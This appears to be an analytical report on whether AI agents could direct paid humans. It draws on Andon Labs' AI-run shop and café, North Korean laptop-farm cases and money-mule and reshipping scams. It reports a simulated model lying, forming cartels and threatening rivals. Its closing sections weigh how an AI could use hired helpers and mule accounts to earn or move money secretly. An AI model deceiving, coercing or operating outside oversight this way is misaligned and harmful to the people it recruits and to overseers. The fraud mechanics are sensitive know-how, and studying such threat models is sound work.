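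Six days before the hiring, Luna had written a staff handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

The dismissal then went through these stages:

1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was the right fit.
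2. Luna found the rules and proposed a verbal warning.
3. A researcher pointed out that several formal conversations had already taken place, and that they included a written warning.
4. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal. As an alternative it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

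The headline that an AI fired a human is true only in a limited sense. People raised the question, supplied a fact that Luna had missed and ended the employment themselves. Luna contributed a judgement, which Andon Labs did not consider harsh. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier".

Reports differ on what Luna had done before the lab stepped in. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs post reporting that Luna and Mona had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The accounts may cover different periods.

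Luna could be strict about things it saw. Claw Times, relaying NBC News, reports that Luna tightened the handbook's rule on phones after it saw a security camera still of an employee using one during a slow hour. Petersson said this felt dystopian. Luna needed only one image to notice the phone use, but noticing a habit of lateness requires comparing 23 shifts. An employee of such a manager is therefore more likely to get in trouble for one lapse on camera than for months of poor work.

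Andon Labs then replayed the dismissal on seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. After a reader guessed that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, the lab tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample. The replays also tested only the easier half of the job, deciding a case that someone had already raised, so they can't show whether a stronger model would have kept track of its handbook for weeks and raised the matter itself.

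Luna's search for a replacement also went badly. It recommended hiring an applicant who had changed jobs often and showed other warning signs. The models in all 21 replays did the same, and some read the many jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the last employee, the models in 18 of the 21 replays switched to checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees. It still arranged a paid trial shift and recommended the applicant again, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one reference, and the applicant was not hired because there was none.

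Nearly every model shared this fault, so it is more worrying than the lost handbook. A manager who believes what applicants say and excuses whatever employees do is pleasant to work for, but lets the workers decide how much work gets done. An AI that depends on them for all physical work has no other way to get it done.

### What the staff put right

The baristas in Stockholm checked Mona's orders without being told to. They explained about the eggs and set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the oddest things it had bought. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that one barista complained to AFP that he could not use the surplus for anything on the menu. By then the goods had arrived, so the staff could keep unsuitable ingredients out of the sandwiches but couldn't get the money back.

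Workers make corrections like these at no extra pay, but a remote manager gets them only from workers who know what the work is for. An AI that hides its purpose from its workers therefore also loses their help in noticing its mistakes. The baristas could see that canned tomatoes were wrong because they knew they were making fresh sandwiches. Someone paid to accept a delivery of tomatoes for an unknown client would have signed for it.

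Staff can only fix problems they have the authority to fix. The Next Web reports that in June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at the hospital Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash, a card or an online payment. The two visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and sometimes did not reply. When the mugs arrived, they were broken.

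One worker in San Francisco called the arrangement nauseating but said he was there because he needed a job, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which relays an article from TIME. This supports the view that wages can largely replace loyalty, at least in a harmless job where the pay is certain.

### What people did for the agents

Luna's own account of its independence, in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, is that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. The description seems fair for routine business, but people had done a good deal to make that business possible:

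- Andon Labs signed the leases and put up the starting money.
- It formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".
- People at the lab approved large purchases and helped with permits.
- They reviewed the dismissal and set the condition about references.

Landlords, employees and inspectors therefore had a real company to deal with. Fortune reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. The two businesses test whether an AI can direct people once someone has made it a manager. They give little evidence of whether it could become one without that help, because an AI with no company behind it would first need to find someone willing to sign for it, and that person could later withdraw the signature.

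### Sales and losses

The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. That is about $330 a day to cover ingredients, rent and wages, though PYMNTS called it a boom in its headline. By early May, sales since the mid-April opening had passed $5,700 and less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. The café had therefore used up at least about $16,000 of that budget. Some of this would have gone on one-time opening costs, so the remaining balance makes the café's day-to-day finances look worse than they were.

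By mid-August the shop had lost almost $40,000 in five months, InternetUA reports. At about $8,000 a month, the $100,000 would last a little over a year of a three-year lease. The Next Web notes that Andon Labs never expected a profit. The news site SFGate visited in September and found no improvement. According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays SFGate's report, the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast.

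It is hard to say how much of the shop's loss came from managing people badly. New boutiques with human owners lose money too, and Andon Labs ran no second shop under a human manager for comparison. The shop could also have lost money because customers didn't like the candles it stocked, even if the staff were never late.

### Stronger models

Luna and Mona made these mistakes while running on models that newer ones have since overtaken. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) describes results that Andon Labs published in July 2026 from Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending-machine business. Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model the lab had tested, and scammers in the simulation could not trick it into paying them. That is a large change from an earlier AI-run vending machine, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away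 its whole stock.

Opus 5 also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Andon Labs had seen a similar trade-off in earlier models. Opus 4.6 had been very good at the simulated business, and Opus 4.8 was worse because Anthropic had removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The lab thinks this training had contributed to both the profits and the dishonesty. The Star reports that Luna was running on Opus 4.8 in August, which would mean that the first AI to recommend firing someone was one of the gentler versions.

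The vending machine result suggests that the leniency may not last, but the simulation had no baristas, so it does not show that Opus 5 would remember a rota or ask about a stove. Petersson expects the leniency to fade because companies are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". A stricter manager would have acted on the lateness sooner, and might also have refused some of those 26 requests for leave.

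## North Korean remote IT workers and the local helpers who host their laptops

Andon Labs gave its two agents a company that could sign leases and pay wages. North Korean programmers who want jobs at American firms can't use a company of their own, because American sanctions have cut their country off from the US financial system since 2016. They apply under other people's names and pay Americans to lend them an address and handle any tasks there. These Americans are called facilitators, and a home full of employers' computers is called a laptop farm.

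The programmer is formally employed by an American company. The facilitator in effect works for the programmer, who sends instructions and pays a monthly fee from another continent and never visits.

### From application to payday

The Justice Department's indictment in *United States of America v. Christina Chapman* describes the scheme. A team abroad steals or rents a real American's identity, writes a CV to match an advertised remote job, and applies. The employer is often a staffing company that places the worker with a client, so the firm whose systems the worker will use may not have hired them.

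The employer then mails a laptop to the facilitator's home, which the programmer has given as their own address. The facilitator connects the laptop to the internet and installs a program that lets the programmer control it and do the job from abroad. One position in the indictment paid $234,840 in total, so at least some employers were satisfied for a long time. In *Christina Chapman*, the head of the FBI's Phoenix office told FOX 10 Phoenix that companies checking their logs saw an American internet address and had no reason to doubt it.

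Wages go into an account that the facilitator or an associate controls, or arrive at the house as cheques. The money then passes through transfer services to people abroad. North Korea's government takes most of it, according to Reuters' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026).

One programmer can hold several jobs. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that some programmers use AI to manage a dozen or more false personas. Employers in the Chapman case reported $952,109 in wages over three years for a single stolen identity.

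North Korean programmers can do almost all of this work remotely, but they need somebody in the employer's country to receive the laptop, switch it on and handle paper cheques.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

In March 2020 a stranger wrote to Christina Chapman on the networking site LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company that placed overseas IT workers in American jobs. By October she was helping them, and she carried on for three years, first in Minnesota and then in Arizona. The indictment describes these physical tasks:

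- She took in laptops and stuck a handwritten note on each, giving the company and the false name.
- She switched the laptops on, logged in, set up the remote connection and fixed it when it failed.
- She printed, signed and posted employment forms.
- She sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, 35 of them to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border.
- She forged signatures on pay cheques and paid them into her own bank account.
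- She arranged for an assistant to collect an employee's badge from an aerospace company.

Some of this work was urgent. One programmer told Chapman that a technician from his employer would set up his laptop on a video call in 20 minutes. The technician could control the screen, but someone had to restart the laptop several times, which the programmer could not do from abroad. Chapman joined the call under the first name of the stolen identity so that she could follow the technician's instructions, and she kept quiet.

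She also had more work than she could do. In August 2023 a programmer wanted his laptop ready the same day, and they argued because she had promised to help others who were starting jobs the next morning. She eventually hired two assistants, according to Gerut.

Chapman billed for what her invoices called "rent," plus technical help and shipping. Her February 2022 invoice was $4,325 for 17 companies, or about $254 each. Over 24 months she charged $176,850, an average of roughly $7,400 a month. That total only includes charges from November 2021 on, but the programmers' associates had been sending her money since March of that year, so her full income may have been higher.

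Federal agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and took more than 90 laptops. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme defrauded 309 American companies and two foreign ones and involved 68 stolen identities. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and money laundering conspiracy. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay a sum equal to her fees.

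The programmers also harmed the people whose names they used. Gerut describes false tax debts, and one person who could not get unemployment benefits because a programmer was working under their Social Security number.

### What facilitators earned

Three more cases have documented payments. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one of them, the case of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, whom a judge sentenced in 2026. Kejia Wang was the American manager and supervised at least five other facilitators, who kept hundreds of computers in their homes. The two men also set up shell companies with no staff or business of their own to make the North Korean IT workers look like employees of real American firms.

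The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers Erick Prince, who supplied programmers through his own company, and Matthew Knoot, who ran a small laptop farm in Nashville.

| Facilitators | Period | Companies affected | Paid to facilitators | Brought in by the scheme | Prison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
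| Chapman | Oct 2020 to Oct 2023 | 311 | $176,850 | over $17 million | 102 months |
| The Wangs and four others | 2021 to Oct 2024 | over 100 | nearly $700,000 | over $5 million | 108 and 92 months (the Wangs) |
| Prince | June 2020 to Aug 2024 | over 64 | $89,000 | over $943,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | July 2022 to Aug 2023 | at least 4 | $15,100 | over $250,000 | 18 months |

On these figures, Chapman received about 1 per cent of what her scheme brought in, Knoot 6 per cent, Prince 9 per cent and the Wang group 14 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the totals for Prince and the Wangs include work by other people, and courts can count only the payments that investigators find. Still, local help was cheap in all four cases. Knoot, who later went to prison for a year and a half for this work, earned about $1,160 a month.

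Riskier tasks could cost more. In March 2023 a programmer offered Chapman 30 per cent of a cheque for about $3,800 to deposit it in her account. Her share would have been around $1,140, more than four times her average charge per company for all of February 2022.

### What the facilitators knew

Chapman's messages show that she knew she was taking part in a fraud. In August 2023 she asked the programmers to find someone else to fill in their employment forms, but offered to keep mailing them. "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents," she wrote. Later that month she printed a false identity document for another programmer and sent it to New York.

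The cheque for $3,800 shows how weak her limits were. When she asked whether the person named on it existed, the programmer said no. She had just told him she could go to prison for this, but she still agreed to try "one more time". Between late March and late June she deposited five cheques in that name.

Timothy B. Lee expected helpers to want an explanation before they would work. Chapman did ask questions, some very direct, but she kept working after getting bad answers. By then she had a regular income from the work, and each new request was only slightly worse than the last.

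It is less clear whether she knew who the client was. According to Gerut, she told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. That is possible, since one programmer had given her a Chinese name as his real one, and many people in China could have ordinary reasons to hide their location from an American employer. But she had sent 35 devices to a city on the North Korean border. She knowingly took part in the identity fraud, and was either unwitting or wilfully blind about the government behind it.

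Chapman's assistants knew less than she did. When a programmer wanted the badge picked up from the aerospace company, she offered to send one of them but warned that "they don't know that you guys use 'borrowed identities'". She then got the programmer to admit that he was not the man named on the badge, and objected that he wanted her assistant to do something illegal. A few weeks later, she received $200 for the pick-up.

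Other helpers knew more from the start. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. According to court documents, Prince knew his programmers were abroad and using false or stolen identities.

Chapman also told one of the programmers that she could not reveal other people's names because she did not know who belonged to which team, and had got people into trouble by doing so before. This compartmentation did not extend to her own house, where every laptop had a label with a company and a false name. The labels helped her run the farm and would have given the agents who searched it a list of victims.

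### How long the schemes lasted and what gave them away

Knoot's laptop farm ran for 13 months, Chapman's and the Wangs' for about three years each, and Prince's scheme for just over four years. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged two more Americans with hosting laptops for about seven years, from 2019 to 2026.

These periods end when agents searched a house or prosecutors brought charges, so investigators may have known about a laptop farm for months by then. Still, the periods show that a facilitator can often operate for years.

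The official accounts of the Chapman, Wang, Prince and Knoot cases do not explain what first led agents to the facilitators. The Chapman indictment does record several points at which particular jobs or accounts failed:

- Two programmers got contract jobs with parts of the Department of Homeland Security, which required fingerprints. One never submitted any. The other reported a death in the family and resigned.
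- A third got a contract with the General Services Administration, another federal agency. He introduced himself at an online meeting and was silent at the ones that followed, so staff ended the contract within days.
- Chapman's bank questioned wages that arrived in her account under another name. It would accept confirmation only from the named man, on a telephone registered to him. The programmers failed to satisfy it, and she lost the account in October 2023.

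Both the fingerprint requirement and the bank required a particular person, so a helper with a different name and fingerprints could not substitute. These failures did not stop the scheme as a whole, because the programmers had dozens of other jobs and Chapman could use another bank.

The programmers continued after the search of Chapman's house. An employer opened a new work-eligibility check on one of the stolen identities on 22 November 2023, nearly four weeks after Chapman's part in the conspiracy ended, according to the indictment. The team had lost its helper in Arizona, but its members were abroad and could look for another.

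North Korean IT workers have also changed what they ask helpers to do. Greig describes an FBI warning from October 2026 that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through interviews, give fingerprints and take urine tests. Fingerprint checks had kept programmers out of two government jobs in 2023, and now the programmers hire people to take such checks for them. Helpers will probably charge more as a result, because a person who gives fingerprints is much easier to trace than one who plugs in a laptop.

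After discovering the scheme, the four or more companies in the Knoot case spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages.

### How many farms, and how much money

American authorities have been searching laptop farms in batches. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states, with about 200 computers. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported 21 searches that month and about 137 laptops. The Justice Department's totals almost certainly include eight searches from October 2024 in the Wang case, which recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices.

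More cases followed. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) describes a November 2025 announcement about facilitators in the United States and Ukraine, whose help had affected more than 136 American companies. By May 2026, the Justice Department had counted eight prison sentences for laptop farmers in five months.

The largest set of searches came in September 2026, when agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas and seized a total of 187 laptops and remote-control devices. An FBI official says in the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) that each laptop may represent one company that has hired a North Korean. Counting laptops is a reasonable way to make a first estimate of the number of companies, but 187 is too high because it includes the remote-control devices.

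The Texas homes held fewer than five devices each on average. The June 2025 sites had six or seven laptops each, the Wang sites about nine devices, and Chapman's house more than 90. The programmers may be spreading their laptops over more homes to lose less in each search, or the FBI may have found the biggest farms first.

Official estimates of the money come from different kinds of evidence, and those for single cases start with payrolls. The Chapman indictment counts $6.3 million in wages that employers reported to the tax and social security authorities under 38 false identities, and puts the scheme's total at no less than $6.8 million. By her sentencing the total was $17.1 million, a figure Gerut attributes to the IRS. The number of companies had hardly changed, so the increase must have come mostly from finding more pay at roughly the same employers.

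Estimates for the whole country are much less certain, because nobody outside North Korea has a list of the jobs its programmers hold. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives estimates of about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 at home, who together bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. The upper figure matches the UN estimate that Gerut cites. The range works out to $62,500 to $150,000 per worker, which is plausible for programmers who may hold several jobs. The Justice Department says individual workers can earn up to $300,000.

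A headline in The Korea Daily's *North Korean Laptop Farm* (2026) calls the Texas network an $800 million scheme. That is very unlikely to be the amount earned through those homes, since it would be over $4 million per device. It might be an estimate for all of North Korea's IT workers.

Chapman's scheme brought in about $5.7 million a year, and the Justice Department calls it one of the largest it has charged. It would take between 44 and 105 operations of that size to reach the national estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. Many laptop farms may remain undiscovered, but some North Koreans also do freelance work that needs no company laptop, and the national estimate may be too high. After Chapman's sentencing, The Record noted that neither police nor security companies had said how many farms they think exist.

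Sanctions target the people who move the money. On 28 October 2026 the American government added ten people and one organisation to its sanctions list, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Two of them are Russians accused of laundering about $3.5 million each, as Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*.

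### What an AI would have to replace

North Korea's government trains programmers in elite schools, sends them abroad in groups and takes most of their pay. The October sanctions name the leader of one such group in Russia, whose job is to watch the workers and make sure they meet their earnings targets.

An AI that can already program needs no school, and its copies need no dormitory or supervisor to stop them running away. North Korean programmers are also outsourcing more of their work. The FBI warning describes some who get a job and then pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. The North Korean then contributes only the false identity and some management by message, and software could provide both.

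The people who move the money would be harder for an AI to replace, and so would trust based on personal acquaintance, such as Kejia Wang's with his former classmate. Chapman's case is closer to what an AI could manage, since her work began with a message from a stranger.

The FBI says the North Koreans have also made threats remotely, by hiring Americans to go to companies and to the homes of people who run laptop farms and intimidate them. An imprisoned crime boss can rely on old lieutenants to do this, but the North Koreans used paid strangers. Each hire also adds someone who knows about the scheme and has committed a crime they could confess to.

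The small number of helpers limits the comparison more than the state's role does. Chapman and two assistants served programmers at 311 companies because nearly all the work was done on a screen. Her own tasks were short and indoors, and the programmer could tell at once whether she had done them by whether the laptop came online. Her case is therefore good evidence that an AI could rent an address, hire someone for occasional physical tasks, and use both to earn money, but it is poor evidence about larger physical projects. A job that needs 1,000 hours of manual work a week would take 25 full-time workers, and they would have to work together, whereas the helpers in the Texas homes could each keep a few machines running without meeting.

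## Money mules and parcel reshippers recruited through fake job advertisements

Unlike Christina Chapman, who knew she was helping to deceive employers, many people who move stolen money and goods think they have found an ordinary job. A money mule receives money and passes it on for someone else. A reshipping mule does the same with parcels, which often contain goods bought with a stolen card. Some mules know what they are doing, but criminals recruit others through fake job advertisements, and one operation can take on hundreds of people without meeting any of them.

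### The offer

Malwarebytes' *Beware of “Parcel Expert” job offers* (2026) reproduces a WhatsApp message from "Elena from the Logistics Department" offering remote, part-time work as a Parcel Expert for up to $5,300 a month. The worker would need no experience and would receive parcels at home, check them against invoices, photograph them and send them on to "distribution hubs". The message named Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart as partners, and versions for other countries name other well-known firms, such as DHL in Germany.

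Other recruiters build whole websites. In November 2026, CyberSec24's *Fake Amazon Job Sites Show Signs of Reshipping Scam* reported that Malwarebytes, a security company, had found several sites with Amazon-like names that offered assistants up to $5,000 a month. Their application form asks for an address, education, past jobs and any felonies, as a real one might. The only question likely to seem unusual is whether the applicant can receive packages.

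Melissa Lanning, who runs a consumer-protection institute at the Better Business Bureau, explains in AARP's *Job Seekers Targeted by a Work-From-Home Reshipping Scam* that the advertisements are vague because fewer people reply when more skills are listed. In her institute's research, the main reason people gave for answering a fake offer was wanting to work remotely.

Criminals recruit people to carry cash in much the same way. Latvian police detained a courier in his sixties in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). He said a foreign company had offered him a job and that he had never met his employer. He collected cash from fraud victims and took it to addresses he received by phone or messaging app. An AI could have sent those instructions, but someone still had to take the cash from him when he delivered it.

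### Three weeks of parcels and a promotion

Cathy Junior, a retired Army Reserve veteran in Utah, needed money for rent in 2024 and put her CV online. A company called PNP Ship called her almost immediately. She looked it up with the Better Business Bureau, it seemed legitimate to her, and she accepted. She told AARP that the job came with online training, a website for messages and the phone numbers of three managers. She was to get a base salary of about $1,800, plus $40 for each parcel she sent on time.

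She photographed the contents of each parcel, repacked them and attached a label the company supplied. The company wanted this done within an hour or two. She and her husband both used wheelchairs, so they loaded the parcels onto the chairs and rode to the post office together.

After about three weeks, a manager praised her work and promoted her to purchasing agent. She would now buy Apple products on her own credit card, and the company would pay her back. Her card was close to its limit, so the manager had her pay off the balance from what appeared to be a company bank account. She started with a watch and moved on to more expensive items. About three days later the payments began to bounce, and the cheque the company had promised never arrived. She estimated her loss at about $9,000, half of it card debt and half unpaid wages.

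During the weeks she handled parcels, the company saw that she was quick and reliable, and she found that its instructions made sense and its managers answered the phone. She would probably have refused to spend $1,500 for a stranger on her first day. Lanning thinks criminals put in this effort because a worker who trusts them can lose much more.

### Inside seven reshipping sites

Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015) examined the employer's side in *Drops for Stuff* (a "drop" is criminal slang for a reshipping mule). Working with the FBI and the US postal inspection service, they obtained records from seven reshipping sites for various periods between 2010 and 2015. The records included parcel logs, shipping labels, workers' identity documents and messages.

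Two kinds of criminal divide the work. An operator runs the website, poses as a shipping company, recruits the workers and rents them out to fraudsters who have stolen card details. A fraudster might buy a laptop and have the shop send it to a worker's home. The worker photographs it, repacks it and posts it with a prepaid label. On the three sites where the researchers could read the labels, at least 85 per cent of the parcels went to Moscow and its surroundings.

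The largest site, which the researchers call Shipping-C, handled 5,996 parcels in nine months through 881 workers, or about seven parcels each. Another, Shipping-F, used 53 workers for 991 parcels in two months. The logs of two more sites list only 82 and 8 workers, but most of their parcels weren't linked to a worker, possibly because the operators had already deleted the accounts. The four sites therefore had at least roughly 1,000 workers in total.

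Few of these workers lasted long. At a site called Shipping-A, people usually received their first parcel within days of signing up and their last about 30 days later, when the operator switched to a new batch of workers. The messages suggest that pay was the reason. One worker asked on day two when the first pay cheque would come. On day 30 the operator promised it by the end of Monday, and the worker kept shipping. On day 35 the operator asked the worker to send off all the remaining parcels first. The worker asked again on day 36 and got no answer.

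Workers could reach the operator only through the site's message system, so deleting an account ended all contact. Hao and colleagues found no message showing that any worker had been paid. Military Consumer, a US government site, warns that people may not discover the scam until payday.

### Why the wages never came

Shipping-A charged fraudsters a share of each item's value: 25 per cent for a pushchair, 35 per cent for a camera and 40 to 50 per cent for a MacBook. Shipping-B, which handled cheaper goods, took a flat $50 to $70 per parcel. The fraudsters kept the rest, less postage, and the workers got nothing.

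Shipping-A promised its workers $2,500 a month, which it had no intention of paying and could hardly have afforded. The study's estimates for the site, 1,911 parcels and $1.8 million a year, work out at about $940 per parcel. An average worker there sent five parcels, worth about $4,700, so even a 50 per cent share would have brought the operator only $2,350.

Workers risked a month of unpaid work, and the criminals could also use the passports and driving licences that workers had uploaded to open bank accounts in their names. Workers' addresses connected them to stolen goods, so the police might come to see them as suspects.

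Operators evidently expected workers to steal some parcels and budgeted for it. If a worker kept a parcel, the operator gave the fraudster a free shipment or up to 15 per cent of the item's value. Workers also began to doubt their employer when fraudsters bought postage with stolen cards and post office clerks asked where the labels had come from. Some operators then banned such labels and fined fraudsters up to $1,000 for using them.

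### The $1.8 billion estimate

The researchers estimated the size of the whole trade with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and make a second catch. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population.

In seven months, fraudsters who used Shipping-A robbed 761 cardholders, and those who used Shipping-C robbed 3,569. Three cardholders appeared in both sets. Multiplying 761 by 3,569 and dividing by three gives about 905,000 victims in seven months, or 1.55 million a year. At an average of $1,157 each, that comes to about $1.8 billion a year.

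That total depends on three matched people. A fourth match would have reduced it to about $1.3 billion, and having only two would have raised it to $2.7 billion. Chance variation in a count of three could put the total anywhere from about $0.6 billion to $8.7 billion. The method also assumes that a card used at one site is as likely as any other to turn up at the second. A bank may cancel a card after the first fraud, which would make matches too rare and the estimate too high. Hao and colleagues call their count of victims an initial approximation, and the $1.8 billion is best treated as one too.

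The figures for single sites are firmer. The researchers' estimates range from $1.8 million to $7.3 million a year. IT World Canada reported that a later investigation by the technology company HPE found a site that handled $1.5 million of goods in 2015 and made its operator $1 million. HPE also found that many of the workers lived in low-income areas.

### Are mules scarcer than stolen passwords?

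In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that the number of mules limits how much thieves can steal through bank fraud, and they developed the argument in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). Such a limit is unexpected if workers are so easy to recruit and so cheap.

Florêncio and Herley start from an American rule that limits a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days. The bank must refund the rest. If anyone with a password could send money away untraceably and irreversibly, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a second account of her own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not survive many such customers. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks can usually reverse a transfer that needs only a password, and that they want a person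 to show identification and sign for an irreversible one.

A thief with a victim's bank password needs someone to accept a reversible transfer and make an irreversible one. For example, the thief might send $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps a 10 per cent commission and wires the rest abroad.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
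| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule can't repay the $8,100, a bank bears the loss.

Stolen passwords were plentiful. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers saw it collect 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, said that most handled a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the criminals. Using every password from that one network would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley thought this surplus of passwords explained why criminals offered them for 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts. If they are right, making passwords harder to steal will not reduce fraud until passwords become scarcer than mules.

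The low prices of stolen passwords are limited evidence of a mule shortage, because they could have other causes. Florêncio and Herley had argued earlier that buyers on criminal markets are often cheated, and such buyers would pay little for a password even if mules were plentiful. Bank checks that stop suspicious transfers would also lower the price, and the two researchers accept that these checks, rather than the supply of mules, could be the bottleneck.

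In a comment quoted in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs objected that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which the refund rule does not protect. Florêncio and Herley had limited their claim about who loses to American consumers. The objection is sound, but it does not settle whether mules are scarce, because a thief who robs a business still needs someone to move the money.

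### What has changed since

Many fraudsters in Britain now persuade victims to make the payment themselves, usually into a mule's account, so they no longer need a password. In *Following the Fraud*, Westmore and Owen (2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Nearly 28 per cent of the money coming in was gone within 15 minutes, and another 25 per cent within an hour. Fast bank transfers made up 57 per cent of the payments out, and only a tenth of the money left as cash.

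These figures come from a single bank, which also funded the research, but they suggest that the mule's account now matters more than the mule's willingness to go to a bank counter. An account can be used more than once, and one person can open several. Spanish police broke up a fraud network in 2026 that had 67 outside mules and at least 800 bank accounts, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). About €94 million passed through the network, or €1.4 million per mule. That is more than a hundred times Krebs's figure, though the network also used 120 business accounts and the mules may have handled only part of the money.

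Gangs can also avoid strangers altogether. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who fly to the United States on temporary visas and open accounts with fake passports.

Thieves still need people to move stolen money, but the number they need is much less fixed than it seemed in 2010. An AI trying to move money secretly could use dozens of people with many accounts each to do what once seemed to take thousands, until the banks close the accounts.

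### How many mules, and how many knew

European police and banks run joint operations against mules with help from Europol, the EU police agency. The totals below come from the European Banking Federation and two of its later announcements, *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
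| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

The yearly changes are a poor guide to the number of mules at work, because the operations ran in different months and with different countries. The ratios are more useful. Police found between 23 and 57 mules for every recruiter, so one recruiter can probably manage dozens of people, unless recruiters are better at hiding. Even if everyone arrested was a mule, police arrested only about one in ten of the mules they identified in 2021 and 2023, and just over one in four in 2022.

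*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), by the fraud-prevention body Cifas, counts more than 13,000 British mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. People under 30 made up 57 per cent of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and to a mule-reporting category that Cifas introduced in 2025. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* explains that the starting point was also unusually low, because banks had filed fewer cases in early 2025 after new guidance on vulnerable customers.

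The growth may have stopped. A rise of 69 per cent to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas also reported over 22,000 cases after the new category was introduced. If that is the total for all of 2025, and Cifas counted every case in the same way, about 14,300 came in the second half of the year. The number would then have jumped in late 2025 and fallen slightly since.

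None of these counts separates knowing mules from unwitting ones. In *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, says only that some mules are unwitting. The age of the accounts does not distinguish them either. About 60 per cent of the mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, but someone who sells access to an account and someone who falls for a fake job may both have banked there for years.

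The reshipping messages are better evidence about individuals. A worker who sends parcels for 36 days and keeps asking about a monthly salary probably believes in the job, because a knowing accomplice would want money sooner. But the reshipping sites also had workers who kept the goods, and some of them may have guessed that the site's owner could not go to the police.

### Replacing everyone every month

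An employer whose workers leave after a month has to keep recruiting just to stay the same size. If reshippers stay for the 30 days that Hao and colleagues observed, maintaining a workforce of 100 takes about 1,217 recruits a year (100 × 365 ÷ 30), or more than three a day.

Shipping-C recruited at about that rate, taking on 881 workers over nine months, or about 98 a month. If each stayed for 30 days, it had roughly 98 workers at a time. Together they sent about 22 parcels a day, or one per person every four or five days. If each parcel took an hour, which is a guess, the group worked about 150 hours a week. Four full-time employees could have done the same amount of work, but the operation would have lacked the roughly 98 addresses its workers provided.

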